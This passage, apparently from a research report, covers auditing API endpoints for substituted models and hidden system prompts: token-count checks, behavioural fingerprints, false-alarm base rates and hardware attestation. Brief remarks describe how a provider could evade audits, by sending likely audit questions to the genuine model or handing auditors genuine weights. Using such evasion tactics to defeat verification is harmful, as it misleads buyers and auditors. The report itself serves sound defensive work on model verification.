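Deviations were more common in Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit, where 11 of 31 Llama endpoints (35%) failed. The closest equivalent in Parikh's audit, a comparison between hosts of the same model, flagged 22 of 96 endpoints (23%). The audits covered different models and used different tests, so the lower figure is not evidence that hosts have become more honest. Differences between hosts are also normal. Parikh reports that the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which asks for random digits and similar strings, could distinguish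 14 of 15 pairs of OpenRouter hosts serving the same model.

### Telling a substituted model from a hidden prompt

Parikh began the follow-up by checking how many input tokens each host billed. Hosts of the same model use the same tokeniser, so they should count the same number of input tokens for the same message. A higher count suggests added text or a different message format. All four mismatched endpoints had higher counts than the other hosts, by 3 tokens for Maverick, 12 for Mistral, 19 for Kimi and 79 for DeepSeek. A hidden prompt could therefore explain each mismatch.

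Four days later, Parikh repeated the 96 questions. The Maverick endpoint again matched Gemma 4, and the Kimi endpoint again matched Kimi K2. The closest match changed to Mixtral 8x22B for the Mistral endpoint and from Qwen to Grok 4.5 for the DeepSeek endpoint. These two endpoints still didn't answer like their claimed models, but the changing matches are poor evidence of which models they served.

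Parikh then sent the questions with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." On many services, a caller's system prompt replaces the provider's default, so an endpoint whose mismatch was caused by a default prompt should now match its claimed model. None of the four mismatched endpoints did, while 21 of the 22 other hosts that returned answers still matched theirs.

This step was most informative for Kimi. Its surplus fell from 19 tokens to one, so the default prompt was apparently gone, yet the endpoint still answered like Kimi K2. The surpluses at the Mistral and DeepSeek endpoints did not change, so any hidden text there may have remained and affected the answers.

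The Kimi endpoint's short replies suggested another cause. Its median reply was three output tokens long, with no reasoning, while the other hosts of Kimi K2.5 reasoned before every answer. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, the three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2, an earlier model that does not reason. The endpoint was therefore probably serving Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off. It could also have been serving Kimi K2 under the newer name, since Kimi K2.5 without reasoning gives the same answers to these questions.

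Parikh asked the remaining three endpoints for the date, any earlier instructions, and the model's name and maker. The bills for these messages settled the Maverick case.

| Endpoint | Date | Instructions | Name and maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect "Llama 4 Maverick" | 20 tokens | 43 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B at its own hosts | 20 tokens | 43 tokens | 24 tokens |
| Llama 4 Maverick at other hosts | 15 tokens | 40 tokens | 21 tokens |

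A fixed hidden prompt would add the same number of tokens to every message. The endpoint's token counts differed from Maverick's by five on the first message and three on the others, and they matched Gemma 4's exactly. Two of three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. A system prompt could have caused those replies, but it could not have replaced Maverick's tokeniser with Gemma's.

Parikh reported the finding to the provider and to OpenRouter. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release of Maverick but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of the report.

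The DeepSeek evidence was mixed. Two other hosts had the same 79-token surplus and still matched DeepSeek, so if all three added the same text, that text does not explain the mismatch. The suspect endpoint also spent 2,100 to 3,800 tokens reasoning about the date and its instructions, while one of those two hosts used 42 to 485. Its reasoning mentioned an instruction that it was "trained by Google", but this is weak evidence because models often invent instructions when asked about them. Its final replies named DeepSeek, and its billed token counts fitted DeepSeek's tokeniser plus a fixed 79 tokens.

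Mistral itself ran the Mistral endpoint. The company may have been serving a newer release under the older name, or the claimed model with a fixed 12-token addition. It was impossible to tell which from its bills, because Mistral's service counts the same number of tokens for both releases.

### What a token count can show

Extra tokens are much more common than substituted models. In Parikh's audit, 19 of the 95 endpoints that could be compared with another host had higher token counts than the other hosts. Fifteen of the 19 still answered like the advertised model. None of the 76 endpoints without extra tokens was a mismatch, so comparing token counts was a good guide to which endpoints needed a closer look.

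The check also cannot detect text that every host adds. It measures the length of an addition but not its content, so it cannot distinguish between different instructions of equal length.

When only its maker serves a model, there may be no other host to compare with, and a large surplus of billed tokens is easier to interpret than a small one. The service billed 1,247 tokens for asking Grok 4.7 today's date, far more than a difference between tokenisers could explain. From the second call on, 1,152 of those tokens came from a cache of text the service had already processed, so most of the added text was the same each time. For the same question, the bill was 243 tokens for Palmyra X5, 211 each for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, and 181 for MiniMax M3.

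A normal bill is weak evidence that a provider has added nothing to the prompt. The five models that knew the date without any visible charge for it were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both showed 11 tokens on the bill, but GPT-6 Astra did not know the date. A provider could presumably also add a secrecy rule or a persona without it showing on the bill.

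In a scan of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, 44% departed from the model's official chat template, the fixed format that marks where each message begins and ends. Wang and colleagues used the token check from that scan alongside AgentProv.

The 44% figure is not the share of endpoints with hidden prompts, because it includes some that used fewer tokens than expected and others whose counts changed from call to call. Only nine endpoints had a constant surplus, which was a single token for five of them and 6, 7, 12 and 25 tokens for the other four. A tenth seemed to receive extra text on some calls only.

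Even the largest surplus, on Llama 3.2 3B, may have an innocent explanation. Meta's official template for recent Llama models inserts a notice with the model's knowledge cut-off and the current date. Wang and colleagues left this notice out of their expected token counts because providers may legitimately omit it. An endpoint that followed the template exactly would therefore appear to have added text. The notice is roughly 25 tokens long, and Parikh found a surplus of exactly 25 tokens on three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints.

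### The 45.8% failure rate among resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* searched the code behind published papers for unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where that access comes from. It found 17, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

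The failure rate comes from three popular services that the researchers chose from the 17. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Using LLMmap with an updated list of models, they found that 11 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one claimed.

| Claimed model | LLMmap's match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
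| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Only four endpoints matched another developer's model. The other seven matched a closely related model, which in two cases was larger and more expensive. A reseller would not save money by replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5, so these two results look more like LLMmap errors or routing mistakes than fraud.

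Hidden prompts could explain some of the 11 failures, but it is hard to say how many. The researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they controlled and found that it wrongly rejected honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 results would be a false alarm. But their description of this test does not mention hidden prompts, and they acknowledge they could not detect "silent prompt preprocessing" at the resellers.

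Two other experiments suggest higher error rates. Wang and colleagues' adapted version of LLMmap raised false alarms in three of 15 cases with a hidden prompt. At that rate, 24 endpoints would produce about five false alarms if every reseller added a prompt. LLMmap's 63% error rate in the *AdaptPrint* study could explain all 11 failures. That rate is probably too high for these resellers, though, because a company selling plain API access has little reason to add a long prompt about event planning or shopping.

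The resellers' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, can be used to check individual matches. The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4 9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from about the same time as GLM-4 9B (2024), scored 3.3%. GLM-4 9B is therefore very unlikely to have produced the endpoints' answers, although Wang and colleagues cite its substitution for GPT-5 as one of their examples from the study. The endpoints may have been running GPT-5 under a hidden prompt, or some other strong model.

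The match between GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B is more believable, because that endpoint's AIME score also fell sharply. But the official GPT-4o mini solved only about four of the 30 problems, so the drop was only a few questions. The study describes DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat as thinking and non-thinking models, so at the two endpoints where they matched, the reseller may only have turned reasoning off, as the Kimi host on OpenRouter probably did. Whatever the cause, the buyer got a much weaker service at one of these endpoints, where the AIME score fell by 39 percentage points.

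The 45.8% figure is therefore the share of 24 endpoints that failed an identification test, but the share that served a substitute model could be much lower. The study's other test, Model Equality Testing, rejected 40 of 66 combinations of endpoint and benchmark, by a count of the published verdicts. Hidden prompts can cause rejections by that test too, so it does little to narrow the estimate.

Some endpoints passed the identification test but gave much worse answers than the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or disabled the model's reasoning. Higher prices did not predict smaller losses of accuracy.

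Results were better at OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, so the study did not count it as an unofficial reseller. For each of the nine OpenAI models that Wang and colleagues tested there, AgentProv found no significant difference from the same model on OpenAI's own service.

### Airline assistants and suspected scammers

An investigator may want to know whether two conversations came from the same assistant, even if its model is unknown. White and colleagues tested the program they had trained to recognise system prompts on this task, using five airlines' public assistants. They collected 50 conversations with each assistant and formed 1,800 pairs, one-third from the same airline and two-thirds from different ones.

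The assistants' subject matter could have made the task too easy, so the researchers replaced the airlines' names, destinations, flight codes and currencies, and removed the first turn. The program's AUC was 0.867 for a single comparison and 0.927 for a majority vote over 50 comparisons.

The result is encouraging, but the test was small. The 1,800 pairs reuse the same 250 conversations, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,800 separate pairs would. Differences in policy, such as baggage rules, may also have remained in the text and helped the program recognise an airline. The airlines do not disclose their models or system prompts, so the result cannot show whether the program detected the model or the system prompt.

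The second test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers, most of them on Bluesky. The program had to decide whether two conversations came from the same account. White and colleagues give an AUC of 0.87 in their summary, but their detailed results give 0.96 for the original conversations and 0.81 after they removed messages that appeared in both conversations of a pair. The lower figure better indicates whether the program can recognise more than a copied script. People rather than language models may have run some of the accounts, since nobody outside the operations knows who or what wrote the messages.

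### How undisclosed models came to light

The Gemma 4 endpoint is the clearest recent case of outside testers identifying the model behind a service. They suspected which model it was from its answers and confirmed it from its token counts, without any admission from the provider.

The company Writer names GLM-5.2 as the base model of Palmyra x6 in its technical report. For the earlier Palmyra X5, the only evidence is its behavioural match with Qwen3 235B. On average, its answer to each of Parikh's questions was about ten times as probable under Qwen3 235B as under the next candidate. Bruckner found that the two models' answers were about as close as two halves of one model's own answers. The 243 tokens on Palmyra X5's bill suggest that it also receives hidden text, which may affect its answers.

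Another case began with an accusation from a supplier, Anthropic, which repeatedly named DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in a 154-page report. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had sent users' prompts and data to Claude. The regulator had reportedly questioned executives from several leading Chinese AI companies before narrowing its inquiry to these two.

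A supplier's accusation is weaker evidence than an admission, but the supplier can see the requests that reach its own service, which outside auditors cannot. That could matter most when a company forwards only some of its traffic, because a black-box test may miss a small share of substituted replies.

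## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in model identification

Pasquini and colleagues wanted LLMmap's probes to get different answers from different models but the same answer from one model under different system prompts. A question that does well on one of these aims may not do well on the other.

Robustness and accuracy tend to conflict because both depend on how much freedom a question leaves. "What is two plus two?" leaves almost none, so neither the model nor the prompt changes the answer. "Name a smell" leaves plenty, so the usual answer can differ between models, but a persona in the system prompt can also change each model's usual answer.

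A probe can avoid the conflict if its answer depends on something the prompt cannot change. The copying errors that Zhao and colleagues used come close, because they depend largely on the tokeniser. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest "glitch tokens", which appear rarely in a model's training data and may therefore produce strange output, but they have not tested how well these work under different prompts. They also point out that a computer could search for probes that meet both aims, but optimising them against many models at once would take a lot of computation.

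### What it costs not to know the prompt

An invented example shows how much an unknown prompt can matter. A service is equally likely to run on model A or model B, and equally likely to have no system prompt or a persona. The auditor asks the service once to name a smell and notes whether the answer is "lavender".

| Chance of answering "lavender" | No system prompt | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% |
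| Model B | 10% | 40% |

An auditor who knows there is no system prompt does best by guessing A after "lavender" and B after anything else. This is right 60% of the time when the model is A and 90% when it is B, or 75% overall. An auditor who knows the persona is in use does best by guessing B after "lavender" and A after anything else, which is right 80% of the time for A and 40% for B, or 60% overall. Averaged over the two cases, an auditor who always knows the prompt is right 67.5% of the time.

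An auditor who doesn't know the prompt has to use the same strategy in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, A answers "lavender" 40% of the time and B 25%, so the best strategy is to guess A after "lavender" and B otherwise. This is right 57.5% of the time, ten percentage points less than when the auditor knows the prompt. It is right 75% of the time without a system prompt but only 40% under the persona, which is worse than chance.

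With two equally likely models and one yes-or-no answer, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ × |A's rate − B's rate|

The difference between the rates is +0.5 without a system prompt and −0.2 under the persona. An auditor who knows the prompt benefits from the full size of each difference, an average of 0.35. For an auditor who doesn't, the positive and negative differences partly cancel and average 0.15.

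The same reasoning works for any number of models, prompts and answers. If P(m, s, y) is the chance that the model is m, the prompt is s and the answer is y, the best possible accuracies are

prompt known: Σₛ Σᵧ maxₘ P(m, s, y)

prompt unknown: Σᵧ maxₘ Σₛ P(m, s, y)

In the first formula, the auditor can guess a different model for each combination of prompt and answer, while in the second the guess depends only on the answer. An auditor who knows the prompt could ignore it and use the second strategy, so knowing the prompt never lowers the accuracy of an auditor who makes the best use of the evidence.

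An auditor who doesn't know the prompt loses no accuracy if the best guess after each answer is the same under every prompt. Suppose the persona changed A's rate from 60% to 45% and B's from 10% to 20%. The best guess after "lavender" would still be A with or without the persona, and the auditor would be right 68.75% of the time whether or not they knew the prompt. LLMmap's second aim is therefore stricter than necessary, because a model's answers can change with the prompt as long as each answer still points to the same model.

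### Four ways to pay for robustness

An auditor can partly make up for not knowing the prompt by asking more questions. Suppose the auditor in the first example asks the same question 100 times under an unchanged prompt. The four possible rates of "lavender" are 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, so the observed rate is evidence about both the model and the prompt. If the answers are independent, the best possible accuracy rises to about 94%, compared with about 99% for an auditor who knows the prompt.

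If the persona lowered model A's rate to 10%, A would answer this question exactly as model B does without the persona. Repeating the question would not tell them apart, so the auditor would need a different one.

Parikh's results give a rough idea of how many more answers are needed to identify a model under a system prompt. Without one, 40 answers were enough to identify the right model 90% of the time. Under the "Ava" persona, it took 124 answers to reach 91%, about three times as many.

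Methods that ignore wording also need more queries, because each reply gives them less information. AgentProv, which compares only which tools a model chooses, distinguished 66% of pairs of different models when Wang and colleagues ran each model on 20 tasks five times. With ten repetitions it distinguished 94%, and with 50, all of them. The full test takes 1,000 queries but typically costs well under a dollar per endpoint, so the added robustness is often affordable.

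Another option is to identify only the model's family. With ten answers per model and no system prompt, Parikh's method named the exact model 54.5% of the time and the right family 63.6% of the time. With 40 answers, the figures were 92.5% and 96.0%. Parikh did not report family accuracy under a system prompt. Family labels would help if a prompt made a model resemble others in its family, but not if it made models from different families resemble one another.

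Family labels can also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues found that in seven of eight families, models' tool choices were more similar within the family than across families. The exception was Hermes, whose models one developer had fine-tuned from three different base models. Each Hermes model resembled its base more than it resembled the other Hermes models. Naming the family is also hard when the exact model has no stored fingerprint. When Bruckner assigned each of 165 models to the family of its closest match among the others, only 59.5% of the assignments were correct, compared with 18.4% by chance.

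A third way to gain robustness is to accept that the test will miss small changes. If a hidden prompt makes the genuine model answer exactly as a compressed copy would without the prompt, no test based on the answers can accept the genuine model and reject the copy. A test that tolerates more prompts may therefore have to accept more altered models.

Small changes to a model are hard to detect even without this problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that text classifiers failed to recognise compressed copies of models, although it notes that the same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at distinguishing different models and about 80% accurate at distinguishing larger and smaller models from one series. A test that also ignores every feature a prompt might change has even less evidence to use.

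The fourth option is to keep the test sensitive and accept more false alarms. Bruckner measured this balance with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with eight combinations, which took about 120 queries.

Those rates are probably too optimistic for a real audit. Bruckner measured false alarms by comparing two halves of the answers collected for the same model under the same instructions. When he compared different providers of the same model, 10 of 34 pairs differed as much as separate models do. Some of these providers may have altered or substituted the model, while others may only have added a prompt or used different software. A threshold loose enough to accept all 10 pairs would also let many substituted models pass.

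### Training on many prompts

A classifier trained on many system prompts learns which model most often gives each answer across those prompts. In the first example, a classifier trained equally on both prompts would learn to guess A after "lavender". It would be right 57.5% of the time, which is the best possible without knowing the prompt. If every service then adopted the persona, the mixture of prompts would no longer match the training data, and the classifier's accuracy would fall to 40%.

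Training can achieve more when the classifier is given many answers, because it can learn how each model behaves under each prompt. But the benefit depends on how the classifier stores what it has learned. When someone adds a model to LLMmap's database using several prompts, the tool averages the signatures into one. In the example, averaging would give a "lavender" rate of 40% for A and 25% for B. A service that answered "lavender" 20% of the time would then look more like B, even though it exactly matches A under the persona. Storing a separate record for each prompt would avoid this mistake, although more records create more chances of an accidental match.

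The tests in *AdaptPrint* suggest that varied references help some methods considerably. Like LLMmap, ZeroPrint, which identifies models from how they complete computer code, improved with them, and its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 78.2%. Model Equality Testing was the least accurate method with either kind of reference, mainly because it often gave many models the same score. Its accuracy fell from 7.5% to 4.2% with the varied references. The tests with varied references also used a shorter list of candidates, which should have made the task easier for every method.

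The references never included the exact prompt under test, but they often included a similar one, because the 18 prompts included several for coding help and two for medical diagnosis. The results therefore don't show how well varied references would work for an unfamiliar kind of service. LLMmap's accuracy fell from 95% on new prompts from its own collection to 37% in *AdaptPrint*, which suggests that unfamiliar prompts can reduce accuracy substantially.

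Training on many prompts can therefore reduce the accuracy lost when the prompt is unknown, but mainly for prompts like those in the training data. It can't help if a prompt dictates every reply, because all models that follow it would answer identically. AdaptPrint reduces the loss differently, by giving the candidate models the service's own replies, which contain clues to the hidden prompt.

### How rare substitution makes accusations unreliable

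The cost of false alarms depends on how many endpoints are honest. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 20 serve a substitute model, and the test catches all 20. The share of accusations that are correct is

20 / (20 + 980 × false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to the false-alarm rates that Wang and colleagues measured under hidden prompts. The first row shows the 5% rate that the tests are designed to allow when nothing has changed.

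| Test | False-alarm rate | Honest endpoints accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test at its intended limit | 5% | 49 | 29% |
| AgentProv | 7% | 69 | 23% |
| Adapted LLMmap | 20% | 196 | 9% |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 53% | 519 | 4% |
| Model Equality Testing | 67% | 657 | 3% |

Even with AgentProv, more than three-quarters of the accusations would be wrong. Most of these errors would remain even if hidden prompts had no effect on AgentProv, because a 5% false-alarm rate is high when only 2% of endpoints are dishonest.

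The measured rates are very uncertain because each comes from only 15 tests under injected prompts. AgentProv's true rate could be as high as about 32%, in which case only 6% of its accusations would be correct. It could also be below 1%, in which case more than two-thirds would be correct. The table also assumes that every honest endpoint has a hidden prompt like those in the experiment. If many have none, the two text tests would make far fewer false accusations than the table shows.

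Repeating the same test on the flagged endpoints would clear few of the honest ones, because their hidden prompts would still be there. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the token counts that Parikh used. If a second check confirmed all 20 substitutions and cleared 90% of the 69 honest endpoints that AgentProv flagged, about seven honest endpoints would still be flagged, and 74% of all flags would be correct.

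### What token probabilities add

Some APIs return the probability of each token along with the text. These probabilities give the auditor much more information per reply, and Cai and colleagues consider their use the strongest software method for checking a model. The method can detect even compression or a minor version change. In March 2025, seven of the 11 providers the researchers surveyed returned at least some token probabilities.

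However, Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities varied between two types of graphics processor and between versions of the software that ran the model. Text also varied, even when Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B always chose the most likely token: the commercial services' replies to 100 queries never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. An auditor therefore still has to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

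Token probabilities also don't solve the problem of hidden prompts, because a hidden prompt can change the probabilities even if the weights are genuine. A dishonest provider could also recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The probabilities of every token in the vocabulary could reveal a pattern that depends on the model's weights and that the prompt can't change. In its last step, a typical model might multiply a list of 4,000 numbers by a fixed table of weights to produce scores for 100,000 possible tokens. The prompt changes the 4,000 numbers but not the table, so the scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways, which depend on the table.

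An auditor with enough complete sets of scores could calculate this pattern and compare it with the claimed model's. The comparison would provide strong evidence about the final table, but not about all the other weights. Cai and colleagues discuss this kind of check but note that hardly any provider returns the full set of scores. Several providers restricted the features that had let researchers reconstruct it.

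### What the weights can prove

An auditor who has the weights can run the model without any hidden prompt. The simplest way to check whether two files contain exactly the same model is to compare their cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the whole of each file. Changing even one weight should give a completely different hash. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that security researchers already use hashes to specify which version of a program they tested.

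A hash can't show that one model descends from another, because fine-tuning or compression changes it completely. For that, the auditor needs a measure that changes only slightly when someone modifies the model. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the model's internal response to harmful requests. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the list of numbers that represents each prompt at each layer. At each layer, they calculate

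refusal vector = (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts) / length of that difference

They then average the vectors from the middle layers into one fingerprint and compare fingerprints by the cosine of the angle between them.

Compressed copies of seven models scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against their originals. Fine-tuned versions scored between 0.68 and 0.93, and merged models between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models scored close to zero. In a test of 76 modified models from six families, the method identified the right family every time.

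The test covered only common modifications, and some others weaken the fingerprint considerably. Two models whose safety training had been removed scored about 0.5 against their originals. A Llama model with many of its weights removed scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against other Llama descendants. These scores are still well above those of unrelated models, so they may be enough to show shared ancestry.

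Xu and Sheng's method can't identify a model's exact version, because a compressed copy scores almost the same as the original. That helps an owner looking for unlicensed copies, but not a buyer who paid for full precision. Having the weights also doesn't prove what a service runs, since a provider could give the auditor the genuine file and serve customers a cheaper model.

### What hardware attestation can prove

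Hardware attestation can connect the weights to the replies that customers receive. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. The process has four main steps:

1. The provider loads the model and its software into the protected environment.
2. The hardware measures what the provider loaded and signs a report that contains the result.
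3. The report includes a key that the protected environment uses to sign the model's replies.
4. The buyer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the expected one for the claimed model.

Ristea and Mavroudis explain that any change to the measured configuration produces a different report. Unlike a behavioural test, attestation can therefore distinguish a changed prompt from changed weights, if the report measures them separately. If the provider leaves the system prompt out of the measurement, attestation can still verify the weights but not the prompt.

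The slowdown from protection appears manageable. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor with and without protection. With one request at a time, protection reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens a second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, output fell by less than 3%, although the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. They tested only one small model, so the slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many processors.

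Attestation still requires trust in the hardware manufacturer and in whoever sets up the system. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation process. The buyer also needs a reliable source for the expected measurement. For a closed model, that source would probably have to be its developer.

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation used particular weights, and it doesn't reveal the weights. Cai and colleagues say that producing such proofs for large language models still takes a lot of extra computation.

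The biggest obstacle to attestation is that the provider has to cooperate. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend it mainly for regulation, where providers may be required to cooperate and a wrong conclusion could have serious consequences. For continuous monitoring and for checking whether research still applies, they recommend behavioural fingerprints, which outsiders can use without permission.

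They also suggest dividing the probes into a public set and a private set that changes over time. If a provider tuned a new model to pass the public probes, the private ones could still reveal the change. But a new system prompt could also change the private probes' results, so the auditor would still have to find out what had changed.
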